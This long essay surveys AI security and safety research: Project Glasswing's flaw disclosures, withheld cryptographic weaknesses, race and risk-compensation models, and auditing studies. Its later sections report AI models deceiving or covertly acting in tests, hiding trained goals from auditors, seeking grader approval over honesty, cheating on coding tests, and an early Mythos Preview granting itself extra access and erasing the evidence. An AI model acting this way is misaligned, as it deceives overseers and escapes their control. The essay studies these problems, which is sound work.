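Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects to their maintainers. Maintainers had confirmed repairs to 97, or 6 per cent. They had repaired 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical, or 14 per cent, according to a report reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write repairs. They were also dealing with many poor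 bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

These shares are far below the half that defenders would need in the extended model. If attackers got an equally good tool and defenders had repaired only 6 per cent of what they found, attackers could still use 94 of the 100 flaws in the example. But the figures come from the first weeks of the project, when maintainers had only just heard about many of the flaws. If all 97 repairs happened in the 45 days after the project began, maintainers would need about two years at that pace to repair all 1,596 flaws. They may well have sped up since, especially if AI helped write the repairs.

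Outsiders had little information for checking Project Glasswing's results. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Anthropic published a list on 22 May of the flaws it had reported and didn't update it until the project was almost five months old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe unrepaired flaws, since attackers would use the descriptions. That reason doesn't apply to regular totals of repaired flaws, which would help outsiders judge whether the head start is working.

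People also disagree about how large the head start was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a large improvement in writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Its conclusion about the model's ability to find flaws was less certain, because the project had also spent far more money looking for them.

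Attackers can't do much without an exploit, while defenders can repair many flaws without writing one, although writing one helps them see which flaws are urgent. If AI improved faster at writing exploits than at finding flaws, attackers would gain more than the model suggests, because they could use old flaws that they previously lacked the skill to exploit.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, and that both models still needed skilled people to direct them. A week later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's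 Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described security experts as calmer than governments.

A quiet first month is weak evidence of what will happen when attackers have similar models. Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one company's model would soon be pointless, because others were releasing capable models that anyone could download. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations signed a letter predicting more frequent and more complicated attacks in the months ahead. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's appeal to use the "defenders' window" while it lasts.

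If that window lasts seven months and repairs take two years, defenders will have repaired less than a third of the known flaws by the time it closes. They would still be better off than if they had started searching at the same time as the attackers. But funding maintainers would probably now do more good than funding the search for more flaws, at least in open-source software, where volunteers often write the repairs.

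### The weaknesses that two companies kept secret

Encryption is slower to repair than most software because both ends of a conversation have to use the same method. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. Publishing them therefore helped cryptographers without giving attackers a system to target.

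Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) were far more secretive about the weaknesses in internet cryptography that they found separately and announced jointly on 5 December. They named no algorithm, and they won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

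This looks like a good case for withholding the details under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. The new "post-quantum" standards offer a fix because they rely on different mathematics, but they will take time to spread. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the work forward from several years away and now expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations will probably take longer. Until they finish, an attacker could use the details immediately, while most defenders could do nothing with them beyond continuing a move they already need to make.

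The secret may not last, though. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. The statement makes that more likely, because other researchers now know there is something to find. MacKenzie describes the same effect after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into an all-out effort partly because the Americans had shown that a bomb could work. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this effect by not naming the algorithms, but they couldn't urge everyone to switch without giving some reason.

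Secrecy also hurts defenders, because people who run a system can't tell whether the weaknesses affect it and so don't know what to replace first. Bitcoin, for example, uses a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that owners have authorised payments. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't specify whether elliptic curves are affected. Official warnings were hard to interpret too. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a notice issued the same day, it and two other agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat.

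In an earlier case, the National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft, until somebody obtained its hacking tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and hit more than 200,000 computers around the world. Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved better than the agency did, because they reported the problem and are pressing people to fix it. But WannaCry's victims also hadn't installed a free patch that had been available for two months.

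It is also uncertain how long the new encryption will last. The companies say the post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses, but they may have others. Mythos Preview helped researchers weaken HAWK, which was designed to resist quantum computers. That is a good reason to keep testing the new standards with the strongest models available, preferably before everyone depends on them. Even a perfect replacement couldn't protect weakly encrypted messages that someone has already recorded.

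## Whether developers answer safer technology by taking more risk

Developers, like attackers, react when a technology becomes safer. They may decide that it is now safe enough to build something more powerful, and the extra power can offset some or all of the safety they gained.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, imagine that researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems, and every company and government learns about it. They ask how the systems that companies release a few years later could be just as risky as before.

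Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, answers that each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. The discovery makes a system of any given performance safer. But a company can also use it to build a more capable system at the old level of risk, and a company that fears losing to a rival has a strong reason to do so. In the model, this can cancel the whole benefit of the discovery. The risk does fall if a company is already at the limit of performance, where further gains would cost too much, because it can't exchange the extra safety for performance.

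### How the gain can disappear

In an invented example, a single developer chooses a level of performance, p, and the chance of disaster is kp, where k is the danger that each unit of performance adds. The developer gains p if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its average payoff is p(1 − kp). Higher performance increases the possible gain but makes it less likely. The payoff is highest when p = 1/(2k), and the chance of disaster is then k × 1/(2k), or one half.

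The k cancels out, so if safety research halves the danger of each unit of performance, the developer doubles the performance and the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent.

Now suppose that nobody knows how to build a system with performance above 4.

| Danger per unit (k) | Performance the developer wants | Performance it chooses | Chance of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
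| 0.125 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 20% | 3.2 |

Halving k from 0.25 to 0.125 doubles the developer's payoff but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. But halving k from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the chance of disaster from 40 to 20 per cent, because the developer is already at the limit.

### How safety research can raise the risk

Suppose a disaster would destroy not only the prize but also what the developer already has, which it values at 2 units. Its average payoff becomes (p + 2)(1 − kp), and it behaves more cautiously. When k is 0.5, it does not use the technology, so there is no risk. When research cuts k to 0.25, it chooses a performance of 1 and accepts a 25 per cent chance of disaster. When k reaches 0.1, it chooses the maximum performance of 4, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Further research makes people safer only once k falls below 0.1.

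*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same result with a different formula and gives aeroplanes as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Making them somewhat safer therefore increased deaths at first. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight less dangerous, because airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly.

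The essay compares safety research to a price cut, because it lowers the risk a developer must take to reach a given level of capability. When something gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it and sometimes spend more on it in total. Similarly, a developer may respond to safety research by pursuing more capability, and sometimes by taking more total risk than before. Total risk is most likely to rise when the developer would rather do without the technology than suffer the disaster, and when fear of disaster is holding the developer far below what it could otherwise achieve. The essay concludes that the added risk can then more than cancel the safety gain, but that in most cases it probably cancels only part of it.

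Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical that risk would rise. In its model, risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins the race, a combination it considers highly unlikely in practice. The first condition is useful for choosing what to research. A method that makes only existing systems safer gives a developer little reason to build a much stronger one, so the essay recommends work on systems that companies were going to release anyway.

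### Rivals and cheaper computing power

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that must repeatedly choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. Making the technology safer can raise the risk at first by tempting the states to use it instead of waiting. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements lower the risk. This turning point comes at a lower level of safety when the states are more hostile to each other, because they are already willing to use the most dangerous version and a safety improvement can't tempt them much further. Hostility still makes the race more dangerous overall.

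The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner, who gives up when hopelessly behind but may be able to win by taking a shortcut when only a little behind. If the rivals are very hostile, the risk can therefore fall when the second state catches up.

Cheaper computing power can lead developers to take more risk, much as better safety methods can. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Suppose that quadrupling the computing power used for performance doubles performance, and that each doubling of performance divides the odds of avoiding a disaster by four. Suppose also that quadrupling the computing power used for safety doubles those odds if performance stays the same. A developer that quadruples both then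 ends up with half the odds it started with. In such cases, a higher price for computing power makes everyone safer because developers buy less of it. If performance made safety only slightly harder to achieve, a higher price would do harm.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, since its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy, though, may make a disaster more likely. This qualifies the argument that a careful company should stay ahead, because a narrow lead may not let it be careful.

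### Moving computing power into safety research

In most of these examples, safety knowledge has required no resources, but companies have to take computing power from other uses to produce it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that starts by using 50 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. At full speed, the modelled company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way.

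A regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger was lower. Slowing capabilities research as well would reduce the 51 per cent figure by less than one percentage point, unless customers gave up more service.

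These figures don't include risk compensation because the regulator also controls how much the company spends on capabilities. A deadline stands in for a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a race between three companies that choose their own speed. Requiring all three to put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent. A common limit on capabilities research would cut it to about 4 per cent, but development would take 69 months instead of 18.

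Both papers take their starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the percentages are not forecasts. The 4 per cent also depends on safety research staying equally productive for almost six years. At the rate Gan assumes, that research would make a system of any given capability several hundred times less dangerous. If researchers ran out of good ideas after two years, the slower pace would reduce the risk much less.

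### What rivals know about each other

Developers also decide how much risk to take based on how far ahead or behind they think they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing their position can itself be dangerous.

In their model, each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In one case, there are two teams whose capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 2, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster.

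| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, a team gains too little from cutting precautions to make it worthwhile. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When both capabilities are public, the leader in a close race cuts precautions to stay ahead. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge is the most dangerous of the three cases. If the teams care less about losing, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but complete ignorance is still safest.

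This result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins, and a number, m, sets how decisive a lead is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 65 per cent when m is 6.

Publishing everyone's capabilities then makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from cutting precautions for the added danger from their competition to outweigh the reduced danger from rivals who are far apart.

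The historical example used to illustrate the model is the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented some of the rush, but even after learning this, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The example also concerns how many weapons a country built, which is only loosely connected with how carefully it built them.

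The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to support research on uranium. In 1947 he said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to develop one.

Sharing the technology itself may have a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's race, if every company published its capability findings at once, all three would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some findings back, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

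### When a warning spurs a rival

A company that discovers a danger in its own model may have to reveal some of its progress to warn people. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives a clearer example of a company reacting to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI said it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

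In Ding's model, a company has proof that a capability is dangerous and can publish it or stay silent. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves. A rival also learns that rushing would be riskier than expected, and sees signs that the company may have made more progress than expected. Companies with a valuable lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it otherwise would.

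In Ding's numerical example, defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4. Warnings therefore lower the risk on average as long as the rival speeds up after fewer than three quarters of them. With a moderate reward for reporting, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, and each warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average. With a larger reward, more companies report, but the rival speeds up every time, and each warning raises the risk by 1 point.

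Ding also shows when warnings must do more good than harm. If a company's only reason for warning people is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn them only when it expects the warning to reduce the risk. That guarantee disappears if the company also gets a subsidy or good publicity for warning them. Anthropic's announcement attracted a great deal of publicity, so the company's decision to make it doesn't prove that it made people safer.

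In the example, companies with a lead to protect can warn defenders privately when rivals react too strongly to public warnings. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large, even if a private warning reaches fewer defenders and cuts the risk by only 2 points. This assumes that the private reports don't leak.

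### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

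The participant who got furthest won a prize worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum chance that differed between groups. The main analysis covered 338 people. The last column below shows the chance of a setback for a winner who chose unsafe development as often as their group did on average.

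| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Resulting chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. The result is useful evidence about risk compensation. To keep the chance of a setback at 51 per cent when the maximum fell to 60, players would have had to choose unsafe development about 85 per cent of the time, but they chose it no more often than when the maximum was 90.

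People took more risks when the maximum risk was only 10 per cent, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit of the lower maximum. They could not have done so under the rules, since even a player who always chose unsafe development faced only a 10 per cent risk. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers added this group later. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the groups with maximums of 60 and 90 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences, the maximum risk had no clear effect on how much risk people took.

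The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared in one analysis, after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, but it barely reached statistical significance. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

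Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. In addition, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas in a real race to build dangerous AI, the winner's mistake could also hurt the loser and everyone else.

### Seat belts and safety lamps

The economist Sam Peltzman started the modern argument about risk compensation in 1975. He claimed that American drivers had responded to the car safety rules of the 1960s by driving more dangerously, and that the resulting pedestrian deaths and additional crashes offset the lives saved inside cars.

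Later studies of seat belts mostly found a smaller effect. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws. Deaths among people in cars fell, and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly, as they should have if belts made drivers reckless. Some people do seem to take more risk when belted, though. In a 1988 experiment with go-karts, Fredrick Streff and Scott Geller found that people who put on a belt after driving without one sped up more than people who had worn one throughout.

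*Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of the effect in American stock-car racing, and suggests why racing differs from ordinary driving. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, whereas a commuter arrives a few minutes earlier. Commuters already have nearly everything they could gain from driving recklessly, so they have little reason to respond to safer cars by taking more risk.

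Methane in coal mines could explode when it met the flame of a miner's lamp. In 1815 Humphry Davy enclosed the flame in fine wire gauze, which let air in but absorbed enough heat to stop the flame from spreading outside it. A parliamentary committee later counted 447 deaths in mining accidents in Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it.

Mine owners had used the lamp to work gassy seams that had been too dangerous before. They resemble a developer who leaves a technology alone until research makes it tempting. But the region was also mining more coal. If output grew by more than about 20 per cent, deaths per ton fell even though the total rose. Damaged gauze or a strong draught could also let the lamp's flame escape. So we can't tell from the figures how many of the later deaths happened because owners took more risk.

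### Are AI developers holding back?

Risk compensation can only happen if developers are holding back because of the risk. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* thought AI companies weren't, and that safety research was therefore straightforwardly good. The author largely agreed about current systems but expected this to change once companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits at great risk.

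Developers have since shown some restraint, mostly in releasing models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, but only after training it. If there were a reliable way to stop such models from helping criminals, companies would probably release them more widely, which would cancel part of the safety gain. Developers have shown much less restraint in training. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research is so short that a safety improvement could not reduce it by much.

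Developers who ignore the harm they might do to others will already be close to the limit of performance. In the models, safety improvements do the most good when these developers adopt them, though careless companies may not do so.

Safety research can also raise the limit on performance, as RLHF did, and Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves this out. Governments could respond by imposing a legal limit. In the illustration, without a legal limit, the developer would choose 4 when k is 0.125 and accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A legal limit of 2 would cut that chance to 25 per cent, and each further reduction in k would then make people safer.

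The effect also depends on whether research removes a danger or reveals one. Suppose the developer in the first illustration, with no limit on performance, believes k is 0.1 but it is really 0.15. The developer chooses a performance of 5 and unknowingly accepts a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If researchers show it the true figure, it lowers performance to about 3.3 and the chance falls to 50 per cent. False reassurance has the opposite effect. If k really is 0.1 and the developer wrongly believes that a new safeguard has halved it, it chooses a performance of 10 and disaster is certain.

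The same reader also argued that if companies differ widely in how dangerous they think a system is, the most optimistic one may go ahead while the others wait. Research that brings their estimates closer together can therefore help even if it doesn't fix any problems with the system, and the reader thought much technical safety work already does this.

How much companies should reveal about their progress depends on how decisive a lead is. Several companies with similar models now share the market, which suggests small leads don't yet decide much. Publishing scores such as OpenAI's perplexity record may therefore do little harm. That could change if AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months keeps growing. Close rivals would then learn from the same scores exactly when cutting precautions might win the race.

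## What research into AI systems has added to safety so far

People who model technology races usually assume that safety research removes some danger, then ask how developers respond. For AI, how much danger it removes is uncertain. Finding out whether its effect is shrinking would require a record of research effort and dangerous behaviour over several years. Suppose 300 researchers cut the share of answers in which AI models deceived people from 4 to 2 per cent, and another 600 cut it from 2 to 1.5 per cent. Returns would have diminished, since each researcher in the second group would have achieved an eighth as much as each in the first.

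No widely accepted record of this kind exists, though researchers have published pieces that could go into one.

### Effort and misbehaviour

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth on LessWrong, estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. In February 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. AI companies employ many of the researchers but don't routinely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't work out total spending on it.

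Figures for misbehaviour are patchier. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, in conversations resembling ordinary use, 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoned answers showed signs of deception, compared with 4.8 per cent for its earlier model o3. But the testing organisation METR later recorded a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). METR measured cheating on set tasks rather than deception in conversation, so the two results don't form a trend.

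Experiments on a single method give clearer evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained the model o3 to consult written rules before acting, including rules against hiding things from people. Schoen and colleagues reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that o3's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The training also made o3 more likely to recognise when it was being tested, and that recognition itself improved its behaviour, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

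On those tests, a second round of work could remove at most the remaining 0.4 points. Returns measured this way have to diminish, but the tests can't measure the danger that remains in situations they leave out.

### Looking for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a secret aim and other groups try to discover it. Anthropic ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in the automated graders that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these errors, and further training taught it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden aim.

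Those three teams could look inside the model and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The game is good evidence that auditors need that kind of access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the training data included the documents that described the errors.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability with simpler methods more directly. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The agent could always talk to the model, and the table shows its success rate with some of the extra tools.

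| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

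The three best tools don't look inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised it by more than 2.1 points.

Sometimes a tool produced a useful clue that the investigating agent did not follow up. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into more readable parts, pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tools.

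In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to audit about as well as the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Their first attempts failed because the model learned to invent alarming findings, which earned it a higher score.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave readable traces inside a model.

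### Turning a model's activity into words

A natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that AuditBench did not include, describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. One of its two models turns the numbers inside the model under study into a short description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about what the model under study is processing.

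Anthropic's researchers used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that it revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and that other methods supported this. In a second case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had given itself extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The tool's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Both were audits of models that a company was actually developing, and in the first case reading the model's answers would not have been enough to show that it had recognised the test.

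The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce often contain false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested their usefulness on a small open model. The model could usually judge the period of a book, or a writer's age group or native language, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. So the tool brought out knowledge that the model had but couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the tool had less to add.

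Bazzani and Mossing also found something close to diminishing returns, though in training one tool rather than in research as a whole. Every score they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, some kept rising while others levelled off or fell, even though the tool kept getting better at recovering the numbers. They suspect that training pushed out facts that help an auditor but do little to recover the numbers. Redesigning the tool improved most of the scores, but not its ability to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

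That ability matters because Amodei hopes that people will one day deduce a model's behaviour from its workings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers edited prompts and asked an AI predictor whether each edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, without success. The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between the two only 0.6 per cent of the time.

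*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) identified, in a single setting, the internal activity through which a change had influenced a model's text. Explaining a known effect is useful for investigating an incident, but it is easier than predicting an effect.

### Pleasing the grader

A model trained with rewards may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. The two aims are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what the developers want. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about their graders.

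Researchers trained two copies each of an early and a late version of o3 on invented documents. Both versions came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. One copy of each learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The copies then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

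| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 sets of coding tasks, the researchers also looked at harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

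Researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority. An earlier version had failed this check because, when the documents described only what EU law required, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders assumed that the leaders would want the same thing. The researchers solved the problem by using documents in which two authorities wanted different things.

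The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show that each new generation of models is more prone to seek graders' approval. But it does make good scores on safety tests less reassuring, since a model that has learned to seek approval may behave well only when it expects to be graded. That expectation doesn't always appear in a model's reasoning. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

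The experiment revealed a problem without fixing it, so a tally of dangers removed would not include it. It could still be valuable if developers change their training as a result. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one possible aid, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect cheating as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

### The case against taking models apart

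Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is the wrong level at which to study something so complicated, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. The numbers that make up an advanced model fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would lose information, probably including the rare cases where much of the danger lies.

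The essay lists interpretability methods that disappointed people. In 2020 researchers tested pictures meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, and found that some barely changed when layers of the model were filled with random numbers. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion parameters did one task, but the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025 DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests. The essay concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

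The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach its author has used to make models more honest and harder to attack. That would still be research into how AI systems work, so the essay argues for spending the money on different research and gives no reason to think that research in general has stopped producing useful results.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues more broadly that running a complex agent in its actual environment may be the most efficient way to predict what it will do, in which case studying its insides offers no shortcut. One reader replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. Nobody can predict each of its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it chose them could predict that it would win. Safety may similarly depend on a few broad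 facts, such as whether a model checks for signs that it is still in training.

The reader's reply also weakens the argument about terabytes, because one sentence is enough to warn that a model behaves differently when it thinks people are watching. Researchers still have to show that they can find such facts reliably, and the failures on AuditBench's harder models suggest they can't yet.

### Are neurons easier to understand than people thought?

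A model's neurons are small units that respond with varying strength to whatever the model is processing. Many researchers came to believe that models run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, an idea called superposition, so they built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts before studying them.

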